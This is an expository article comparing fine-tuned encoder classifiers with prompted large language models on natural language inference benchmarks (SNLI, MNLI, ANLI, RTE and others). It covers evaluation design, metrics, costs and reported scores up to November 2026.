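# Large language models and fine-tuned classifiers on natural language inference: which does better, and how to compare them fairly

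## The task and the two kinds of system

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a short text, the hypothesis, follows from another text, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "Maria took the 8:15 train to work this morning," the hypothesis "Maria travelled by rail today" follows from it, so the pair gets the label *entailment*. "Maria had a window seat" may or may not be true, so its label is *neutral*. "Maria stayed in bed until noon" conflicts with the premise, so its label is *contradiction*. The order of the texts matters, because taking the 8:15 train entails travelling by rail but not the reverse. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment.

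Developers use NLI systems to check whether a retrieved passage supports an answer, or whether a sentence in an automatic summary follows from the original document. For years the best were fine-tuned classifiers, comparatively small models that learn the task from labelled pairs. A large language model ("language model" from here on) can attempt the same task with only a written instruction.

"Follows" has a looser meaning in NLI than in logic. A premise strictly entails a hypothesis if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Under the working definition in NLI, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Ido Dagan and collaborators developed this definition for a series of contests that began in 2005. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows where the two definitions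 give different results. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" leads ordinary readers to conclude that some passengers died, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. "There are Algerians in Paris" strictly entails "There are Algerians in France" only with the added premise that Paris is in France. Strict entailment also holds in cases where the working definition does not. A self-contradictory premise strictly entails every hypothesis, however unrelated, and a few axioms entail theorems that no ordinary reader could derive.

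Korman and colleagues also find a fault in the working definition. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that they are reading something, but that is not entailment. Their revised definition requires that the reader be justified in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the premise asserts. In practice, the labels in NLI datasets mostly record what ordinary readers concluded, and competent readers disagree about some pairs. A system that reasons strictly would answer "neutral" to the crash example and could be marked wrong.

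### The datasets

Six English datasets recur in comparisons of classifiers and language models. The oldest, RTE, comes from the contests that Dagan and collaborators started. The organisers took their pairs from applications such as question answering and information extraction, and in most of the early contests systems only had to decide whether the hypothesis followed. Most later work uses a version that pools several contests but still has only about 2,500 training pairs, according to the dataset summary in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

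Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, got past this limit by paying people to write hypotheses. Their dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo itself. For each caption they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Four more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's, became the gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. About 98% of these pairs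 got a gold label, and all five people agreed on 58%.

SNLI's photo captions describe simple, visible scenes, so the dataset contains little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which was built with almost the same method but takes its premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. MNLI has 433,000 pairs. Its training data cover five of the genres, and its test data cover all ten. Scores on the five training genres are called "matched", and scores on the other five are called "mismatched".

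Workers who must quickly invent a false sentence fall back on habits, such as adding "not", and the resulting wording can reveal the label without the premise. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) therefore asked workers to write hypotheses that would fool a model. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw which label the model chose. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the two later rounds. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has a separate test set for each round, containing only hypotheses that passed this check.

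This way of picking items affects any comparison on ANLI. The opponents were all fine-tuned classifiers: BERT in round one, then stronger RoBERTa models in rounds two and three. The BERT model scores 0% on the round-one test set by construction. It scored 28.9% on round two, below chance, although the workers in that round were writing against RoBERTa. The weaknesses they found seem to be common to this whole family of classifiers, as Nie and colleagues also concluded. Nobody in the project was trying to fool a large language model, so part of any language model's lead on ANLI may come from how the items were selected.

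Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write most of the text in *WANLI*. They looked for MNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa classifier's predictions had varied during training, gave GPT-3 small groups of similar pairs, and had it generate new pairs in the same pattern. They kept the new pairs that would probably also have been hard for the classifier. Two crowdworkers then reviewed and labelled each pair and could revise its wording, though only 3.5% of the final 107,885 pairs were revised.

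Unlike the other datasets, SciTail uses sentences that nobody wrote to test inference. In *SCITAIL*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) made the hypotheses by turning school science questions and their correct answers into statements, and used sentences retrieved from the web as premises. Five workers judged each sentence, and the final dataset includes only pairs with at least 80% agreement. It has 27,026 pairs and two labels, entailment and neutral, because contradictions were rare in the pilot.

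### How a fine-tuned classifier works

The core of the classifier is an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole text at once and gives each word, or piece of a word, a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the words on both sides of it. BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT are encoders. Developers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by having the network predict hidden words.

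For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis go into the encoder together, with a marker between them and another at the front. Because they share one input, the numbers for each word in the hypothesis can reflect the premise. The vector at the front marker, $h$, stands for the pair as a whole. A small output layer turns it into three scores and then into three probabilities:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

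Here $W$ is a matrix with one row per label, $b$ is a list of three numbers, and $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

At the start of fine-tuning, the output layer's weights are random, so its answers are useless. For each labelled pair, the training program computes the loss $-\log p_{\text{gold}}$, which is small when the correct label has a high probability. It then adjusts the weights of the output layer and the encoder slightly to lower the loss. A few passes over the data are enough; *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used three. The finished classifier takes little compute to run and can only answer with one of its three labels. In MNLI's case, it has also been trained on about 390,000 examples of how one group of annotators applied those labels. This helps a great deal on test items from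 the same source, but may help much less on text from other sources.

### How a language model does the same task

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and most then train it further to follow instructions. To use one for NLI, the experimenter describes the task in a prompt. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, used a plain prompt: "Does the premise entail the hypothesis? Answer exactly one word in lowercase", followed by the label names, the two texts and the word "Answer". This method is called zero-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model.

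The experimenter can let the model write its reply and look for a label in it. The other common method is to compare how probable the model finds each label as the next piece of text. A label $y$ may consist of several word pieces $y_1, y_2, \dots$, so its score after the prompt $X$ is a sum:

$$L(y \mid X) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The label with the highest score wins.

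Few-shot prompting puts some labelled pairs into the prompt before the question, again without changing the model. How much this helps depends on the model. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on five datasets and found poor zero-shot accuracy on all but one dataset. A single example improved accuracy greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they had to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Newer base models can do well without examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 89% zero-shot accuracy on MNLI from OLMo 3 32B, which answered with the label word.

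Some models write out intermediate steps before they give a label. This makes each item slower and more expensive to label, and the provider may return only the final answer, without the probabilities. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran one such model, Grok 4.7, on 400 items per task, compared with 2,000 MNLI items for the other hosted models.

A language model, like an encoder, can be fine-tuned on labelled pairs, and the effect can be large for a small model. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion weights scored 34.3% on SNLI before fine-tuning, which is about chance, and a system built on it reached about 89% afterwards. Comparing a zero-shot language model with a fine-tuned encoder therefore can't separate the effect of the type of model from the effect of learning from the dataset's own labels.

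### Why current scores are scattered

Progress on NLI was once easy to follow because papers routinely reported scores on GLUE, a benchmark that combined nine language tasks, including MNLI and RTE, into one score. *BERT* (2018) reported that the larger of its two original models scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT, and 86.7% on MNLI. Within months, Liu, He and colleagues raised the GLUE score to 82.7 with a model built on BERT (*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, 2019). RoBERTa then reached 90.2% on MNLI and the large DeBERTa 91.1%, according to figures collected by Dikaios and colleagues. GLUE soon needed a harder successor, SuperGLUE.

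In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on part of ANLI, reported low scores and concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose language models. According to Madaan and colleagues, no other major language model release up to 2024 included an NLI score. Developers had moved on to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In November 2026, Dikaios and colleagues still found few reported NLI scores.

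Current scores therefore have to come from separate studies, whose results don't agree well. Dikaios and colleagues list MNLI results for Mistral 7B of 63.4%, about 67%, and their own 72.2%. The studies differed in their prompts and choice of examples, and one used the base version of the model. This spread of almost nine points is about twice the gap between BERT and DeBERTa.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and chance

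Accuracy is the share of test items that a system labels correctly. Random guessing among $k$ equally common labels gives an accuracy of $1/k$, so chance is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. A score of 60% is respectable on ANLI, which has three labels, but poor on RTE, which has two. When some labels are more common than others, a system can beat random guessing by always giving the most common one.

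| Dataset | Made by | Labels | Training pairs | Test pairs | Accuracy from always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (GLUE version) | contest organisers | 2 | about 2,500 | about 3,000 | about 50% |
| SNLI | Bowman and colleagues | 3 | 550,152 | 10,000 | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Williams and colleagues | 3 | 392,702 | 20,000 | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |
| ANLI | Nie and colleagues | 3 | 162,865 | 3,200 | 33.3% |
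| WANLI | Liu and colleagues | 3 | 102,885 | 5,000 | 47.9% |
| SciTail | Khot and colleagues | 2 | 23,596 | 2,126 | 60.3% |

Macro-F1 guards against this. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the items with that label that the system finds. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one:

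$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_{1,i}$$

On the WANLI test set, where 2,397 of the 5,000 pairs are neutral, a system that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 47.9%. Its F1 is 0.65 for neutral and zero for the other two labels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.22.

Macro-F1 is also useful on balanced data, because language models often lean towards one answer. Dikaios and colleagues report both accuracy and macro-F1 on MNLI. For Gemma 2 9B, both are about 0.809. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B has an accuracy of 0.504 and a macro-F1 of 0.454, which suggests that its performance is uneven across the three labels.

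## Deciding which comparison to run

"Which is better?" can mean at least four things here, and the published answers differ depending on which is meant. An experimenter needs to choose one meaning before picking any models, because that choice determines which systems may be included and what each may be given.

### Four questions

If no labelled pairs exist for the task, the comparison has to use both systems without further training. A language model can be given an instruction, but a pretrained encoder can't be used on its own because its output layer still has random weights. It has to be replaced by a classifier already trained on public NLI data, and the experimenter should report which data. If that classifier was trained on MNLI and the test is also MNLI, the comparison doesn't meet the no-label condition.

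*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared models without task labels on 22 English datasets that sort texts by topic, sentiment, intent or emotion. Encoders with no further training had an average macro-F1 of 0.27 to 0.30. The best ready-made NLI classifier reached 0.60 by treating the text as the premise and a description of each category as a hypothesis. The best prompted language model, with 12 billion weights, reached 0.67. Aarab tested no larger language models, so the strongest current ones may well be further ahead. On an actual NLI test, the gap could be smaller or reversed, because the ready-made classifier was built for that task.

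If labelled pairs exist, a fair comparison gives both sides the same ones. The encoder trains on them. The language model may train on them too, or the experimenter may put some in the prompt or use them to find a better prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, show how much access to the labels affects the result. They replaced the methods in 24 papers from language-technology conferences with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer and needs no training. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's own labels. On INLI, an NLI dataset with four labels, Jev scored 76.8% and the paper's method 92.4%.

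Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several kinds of system the same 500 training labels on 13 of the tasks. For each system they calculated how much of the gap between Jev and the paper's method it closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{s_{500} - s_0}{s_{\text{paper}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is Jev's score with a prompt alone, $s_{500}$ is the system's score with 500 labels, and $s_{\text{paper}}$ is the score of the paper's method. Fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap between $s_0$ and $s_{\text{paper}}$. An automatic search for better questions to ask Jev closed 72%, which Šuppa and Kopčan treat as roughly level with the encoders. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion weights, closed 97%. So the trained methods usually beat an untrained model, but with equal labels the large language model beat the encoders.

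The result could depend on whether there are 50 labels or 50,000. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples. Some tasks needed only a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy, while others needed thousands. Gains mostly levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

Many developers care most about text unlike anything in the training data. In a comparison on such text, both systems may use labelled pairs from the original source, but neither may use any from the new one, even to choose a prompt or decide when to stop training. Putting three new-source examples in the prompt would also break this rule, because it would give the language model a small training set that the classifier never had. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared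 fine-tuning language models on MNLI pairs with putting MNLI pairs in the prompt. Fine-tuning did better overall, both within a genre and across genres. This is a mild test of new text, since the same project labelled all of MNLI's genres under the same instructions.

The last question is which system gives the best result for a fixed budget. Any system can be included, and the budget has to cover labelling, training and running it. Je and Raffel worked out the trade-off between labelling and training for a target of 95% of human-level accuracy. Labelling 5,000 examples at the start wasted about 1,700 labels per task on average, whereas adding labels in steps wasted none but took five extra training runs.

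### The grid

Two choices define each system: the model family and the use it makes of labels.

| | No labels from the task | A few labelled pairs in the prompt | Fine-tuned on labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Only a ready-made classifier, trained on other NLI data | No equivalent, because the classifier takes no instructions or examples | The usual fine-tuned classifier |
| Language model | Zero-shot prompting | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuned language model |

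The most common comparison is between the top right cell and the bottom left. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) compares four fine-tuned models with zero-shot GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a one-line prompt for the GPT models that names the three labels but doesn't define them. All the models answer the same fixed items, so their scores can be compared directly, but the scores don't show whether the model family or the labels caused the gap.

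A result from the bottom right cell splits the gap in two. Write $E$ for the encoder's score and $L$ for the language model's:

$$E_{\text{tuned}} - L_{\text{zero-shot}} = (E_{\text{tuned}} - L_{\text{tuned}}) + (L_{\text{tuned}} - L_{\text{zero-shot}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the model family and the second is the effect of training on labels. This separates the two effects cleanly only if both $L$ scores come from the same underlying model, which is getting harder to do with commercial models. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, so most researchers will have to use an open model such as Qwen for both scores.

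### What to match or report

Some things can be equal on both sides. Where they can't be, the reader needs the figures.

- Labelled examples. The count should include the pairs in the prompt and any that the experimenter used to choose settings. Šuppa and Kopčan's systems had a validation set on top of their 500 training labels. Scores at several sizes are more useful than a score at one.
- Tuning effort. Someone who tries forty training configurations and one prompt has mostly measured their own effort. With the same labels and the same model, Šuppa and Kopčan's search closed about twice as much of the gap as GEPA, an existing prompt-improvement tool, did with its standard settings.
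- Information in the prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan gave Jev the same information as the method it replaced, and quoted each paper's own label definitions. A classifier also picks up unwritten habits of the annotators from its training pairs, and a prompt can't match that unless someone writes them down.
- Test items. Both systems should answer the same ones, and preferably the whole test set. Researchers often use a sample for paid models to save money, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with Grok 4.7. At 80% accuracy, their 400 items per task give a margin of error of about four points either way.
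- Model version and date. Šuppa and Kopčan sent every Jev request to a single dated snapshot. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so "the latest GPT" would mean little a few months later.
- Cost and speed. These need the hardware, the number of items processed at a time, the length of the inputs and outputs, and the price on a stated date.

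### Relation extraction as an example

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, show what matching can change on a different task, relation extraction. In this task, a system reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as "educated at", from a list. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five small language models and compared them with two large commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got the list of relations but no training on the task. The scores below are F1, pooled over all relations except "no relation" and averaged over seven general datasets.

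| System | Fine-tuned | Examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | yes | 2 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | yes | 0 | 0.714 |
| RoBERTa-base (encoder) | yes | not applicable | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 0 | 0.662 |

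The best small models had two worked examples in the prompt and the commercial models had none, so Christou and Tsoumakas added a comparison in which neither side had any. Llama fell only from 0.844 to 0.821 and still beat both commercial models on all seven datasets, so Christou and Tsoumakas attribute its lead to fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen model's score of 0.828 is the paper's headline result, but without the examples it scores 0.714, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 13.5 points to about two. Nobody ran the comparison in which GPT-5.4 also gets two examples.

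The choice of test items also affected the result. Christou and Tsoumakas first scored the commercial models on only a sample of the items, and those models appeared to be ahead on GIDS, a dataset with four relations. On the full test set, the two best small models were ahead, scoring 0.844 and 0.883 against 0.791 for GPT-5.4 and 0.799 for Claude.

Training on labels seems to account for most of RoBERTa's lead over GPT-5.4. RoBERTa scored 0.133 higher than GPT-5.4, but only 0.005 higher than the fine-tuned Llama, which beat GPT-5.4 by 0.128. That 0.128 also reflects differences between Llama and GPT-5.4 other than fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, though, the small Llama would presumably do worse than GPT-5.4, so 0.128 probably understates what the labels contributed. The RoBERTa models and the small language models were each trained only once, so a difference of 0.005 between them is too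 small to show which is better.

### Cost and speed

Christou and Tsoumakas estimate speeds for a prompt of about 150 tokens (word pieces) and an answer of about five. The same sizes will do for an example of one million premise–hypothesis pairs, because the one-line instruction in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* takes up roughly 30 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for two short texts.

Their smallest model, with 360 million weights, takes about 18 milliseconds per item on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, or five hours for a million items. On an ordinary processor, it takes 120 milliseconds per item, or about 33 hours for a million. Assuming the card rents for 50 cents an hour, running a million items on it would cost $2.50. An encoder of similar size should cost less because it processes each pair once and generates no text.

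With a paid model, you pay for 150 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. The GPT-6 prices below are from OpenAI's price list, and the GPT-6.2 Astra price is from a price tracker, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| System | Dollars per million tokens, in / out | Cost of one million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned model, rented card | not applicable | about $2.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | $17.50 |
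| GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 | $350 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | $1,400 |

These figures assume the model outputs only the label. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each label, the bill would rise to $13,400. Adding ten labelled pairs of about 50 tokens each to the prompt would raise the Luna bill from $17.50 to $67.50, before any discount for repeated text.

The prices also go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut those prices by 80% on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). GPT-6 Luna followed in September at half the reduced price or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The million pairs would have cost $180 in June, $36 in August and $17.50 by late September.

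Labelling can easily cost more than either system's running costs. With $n$ labels at price $A$ each, a training cost $C$, and running costs per pair of $c_{\text{LM}}$ for the language model and $c_{\text{clf}}$ for the classifier, the classifier becomes cheaper once the number of pairs passes

$$N^* = \frac{nA + C}{c_{\text{LM}} - c_{\text{clf}}}$$

If 2,500 labels cost 20 cents each and training costs $8 (16 hours on the same rented card), the classifier costs $508 before it processes any pairs. It becomes cheaper overall than GPT-6.2 Astra after about 360,000 pairs, and cheaper than GPT-6 Luna after about 34 million. A developer with fewer pairs than that and no labels would need a reason other than price to prefer the classifier to Luna, such as higher accuracy or a rule against sending the texts off-site.

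## Results where the classifier was trained on the benchmark

On SNLI and MNLI, the best fine-tuned classifiers still beat language models given only an instruction, though on MNLI the lead has shrunk to a few points at most. On ANLI, several language models with no labelled pairs in the prompt beat a classifier trained on more than a million pairs, including ANLI's training pairs.

### Scores from November 2026

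Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller RoBERTa model, on MNLI and separately on RTE, and averaged the results of three training runs. For ANLI, they used a RoBERTa-large classifier that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI (fact-checking claims recast as NLI pairs). They prompted eight language models with the premise, the hypothesis and the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" For RTE, they used a yes-or-no question instead.

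All scores are accuracies in per cent. The ANLI column averages the three rounds.

| System | Fine-tuned on labelled pairs | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base for MNLI and RTE, large for ANLI) | yes | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | no | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | no | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | no | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
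| Mistral Large 3 | no | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | no | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | no | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | no | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |

On MNLI, three of the eight language models beat RoBERTa-base by 1 to 1.5 points. The other five are behind it, GPT-4o by 6 points and Grok 4.7 by 16. On RTE, all eight beat RoBERTa-base, by 9 to 21 points. On ANLI, six of the eight beat RoBERTa-large, including Qwen3.8-27B by about 19 points and Grok 4.7 by about 22.

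The language models' order on MNLI is odd. Grok 4.7 has the best ANLI score but the second-worst MNLI score. Some of the low MNLI scores probably come from a preference for one label. Each label is correct for about a third of the MNLI items, but Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 63% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 52%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. A model with such a preference may distinguish the pairs fairly well but still put the boundary between two labels in the wrong place. The one-line question also leaves out MNLI's label conventions, which may have lowered the language models' scores.

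Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a single prompt for each task, and they note that another wording, or letting the models reply freely, could change the absolute scores. They also switched off reasoning for every model except Grok 4.7, which can't run without it. Grok's sixteen-point deficit on MNLI is far outside the four-point margin of error for 400 items, but one model is too few to show whether reasoning helps on ANLI or hurts on MNLI. The RTE development set has only 277 items, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about three and a half points, which is too wide to rank Qwen, OLMo 3 32B, Grok and DeepSeek. The classifiers didn't get much tuning either, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained all their own encoders with the same settings.

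The strongest current language models are missing from the table because no one seems to have published scores on these benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4. The newest models with scores appear to be Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

### Stronger classifiers on MNLI and SNLI

RoBERTa-base is a fairly weak baseline on MNLI, and DeBERTa is the usual model to beat. The original version, from *DeBERTa* (2020), uses separate vectors for a word's content and position, and was pre-trained on about half as much text as RoBERTa. The base model scores 88.8% on MNLI and the large model 91.1%.

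*DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) then changed the pre-training task. The encoder learns to detect words that a smaller helper network has replaced with plausible alternatives, rather than to predict hidden words as BERT does. With a limited set of pre-training text, this change alone raised the base model from 86.3% to 88.8% on MNLI. The two networks shared one table of word vectors, and their training pulled it in opposite directions. Stopping the encoder's training from altering the helper's vectors brought the score to 89.3%. With the full pre-training text, DeBERTaV3-base reached 90.6%.

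These scores are for MNLI's matched development set, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used, so OLMo 3 32B is 1.3 points behind DeBERTaV3-base and 1.8 behind DeBERTa-large. The highest MNLI score that Dikaios and colleagues list is 92.2%, for T5, which encodes the sentence pair and generates the label as text. Small prompted models are much further behind. Gemma 2 9B, the best of the five that Dikaios and colleagues tested, scored 80.9% even with the best of several prompt set-ups, ten points below DeBERTa-large.

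*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* is mainly about slang and emoji, but it also reports accuracy on the original text of the SNLI and MNLI development sets.

| System | Fine-tuned on the benchmark | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 355 million weights | yes | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| ELECTRA-small, 14 million weights | yes | 89.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 66.7 | 65.6 |

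RoBERTa-large leads GPT-4o-mini by five points on SNLI and eight on MNLI. The paper reports margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the standard formula gives 0.5 to 0.9 for sets of just under 10,000 items. Both leads are much larger than any of these margins.

ELECTRA-small has about a twenty-fifth as many weights as RoBERTa-large, yet it beats GPT-4o-mini by a point on SNLI and trails it by a point on MNLI. Its score is 7.6 points lower on MNLI than on SNLI, while RoBERTa-large's is 2.6 points lower. SNLI's photo captions cover a narrow range of scenes, and 550,000 training pairs seem to be enough for even a very small encoder to learn them. MNLI covers ten genres, so a small encoder has more to get wrong.

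GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MNLI, close to the 81.5% that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got from the larger GPT-4o with a different prompt. They tested GPT-4o on a sample of 2,000 items, so the one-point difference could easily be chance. Both GPT models scored well below OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8.

### The ChatGPT comparisons of 2023

*Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding et al., 2023) made an early claim, within months of ChatGPT's release, that a chatbot could beat fine-tuned classifiers at NLI without training on the task. It reported that ChatGPT beat all four fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models in the comparison by a large margin on inference tasks. On MNLI's matched set, ChatGPT scored 89.3% and RoBERTa-large 88.0%.

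Each MultiNLI test set had 75 items, 25 per label. On the matched set, ChatGPT got 67 right and RoBERTa-large got 66. On the mismatched set, ChatGPT got 61 right and RoBERTa-large got 68. On RTE, with 50 items, ChatGPT got 44 right and RoBERTa-large got 42. A score of about 89% on 75 items has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

Zhong and colleagues also tried other prompts. Adding one worked example cut ChatGPT's matched score from 89.3% to 80.0%. Asking it to think step by step raised the mismatched score from 81.3% to 89.3% but slightly lowered the matched score. The two large changes amount to six or seven items each, too few to tell which prompt was better.

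*Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Nakov, 2023) cited the matched result as a sign of what language models could do without training on the task, and noted in a footnote that ChatGPT might have seen the test data. In the paper's own experiments, however, ChatGPT did worse than fine-tuned classifiers. On ChaosNLI, a set of SNLI and MNLI pairs on which people often disagree, a BERT-base classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI beat zero-shot ChatGPT by 74.7% to 49.1% on the SNLI part and by 55.8% to 47.9% on the MNLI part. ChatGPT also trailed a fine-tuned BERT-base on MedNLI, a set of clinical texts, but only by about four points.

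GPT-3.5-turbo scored 65.6% on the full matched set, which is another reason to doubt the 2023 figure. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model at the time, yet it scored 24 points higher on 75 items, a gap too wide for chance alone to plausibly explain. The model versions differed, and so did the prompts. Zhong and colleagues let ChatGPT explain its answers, while the later test allowed only one-word answers.

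On RTE, *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023) compared ChatGPT mainly with other large language models, so its results are of little use for comparing ChatGPT with small encoders. It found, as Zhong and colleagues had, that ChatGPT was better at recognising entailment than non-entailment. In Zhong and colleagues' RTE sample, ChatGPT was right on 96% of the entailment pairs and 80% of the others.

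*Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) is more useful for interpreting the November 2026 scores, because its RTE classifier, RoBERTa-large, was much stronger, at 92.8%. ChatGPT scored 90.5% with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. It reached 93.1% only after additions that included examples chosen for their similarity to the test item, several prompts per item, written reasoning and a step in which the model checked its own answer. On CommitmentBank, another small NLI dataset, ChatGPT's best score was 96.7% and RoBERTa-large scored 98.2%.

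RoBERTa-base's 70.8% on RTE is well below 92.8%, and the other small encoders in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests did worse: BERT-base got 64.0% and ModernBERT-base 58.7%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. RTE has so few training pairs that a classifier's score depends heavily on the encoder's size and how the experimenter trains it. The best language models in November 2026 have a twenty-point lead over a small encoder trained on few examples, but their lead over the RoBERTa-large of 2023 would be roughly zero.

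The evidence for language models on MNLI has improved greatly since then. In 2023, the claim that a language model could match RoBERTa-large depended on a single item out of 75. By November 2026, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3 32B and Qwen3.8-27B had scored within two points of RoBERTa-large on all 9,815 development pairs, without examples, reasoning or any of the additions that ChatGPT had needed.

### ANLI, round by round

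The ANLI averages hide large differences between the rounds. In *Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ANLI with reinforcement learning. The next table adds their results.

| System | Use of ANLI training pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 73.5 | 49.3 | 45.5 |
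| OLMo 3 7B | no | 63.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | no | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 79.8 | 70.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | yes, round 3 only | 83.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The OLMo scores here are centred accuracies. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all items before choosing a label, which removes a constant preference for one answer. Without this step, both OLMo averages are about two points lower.

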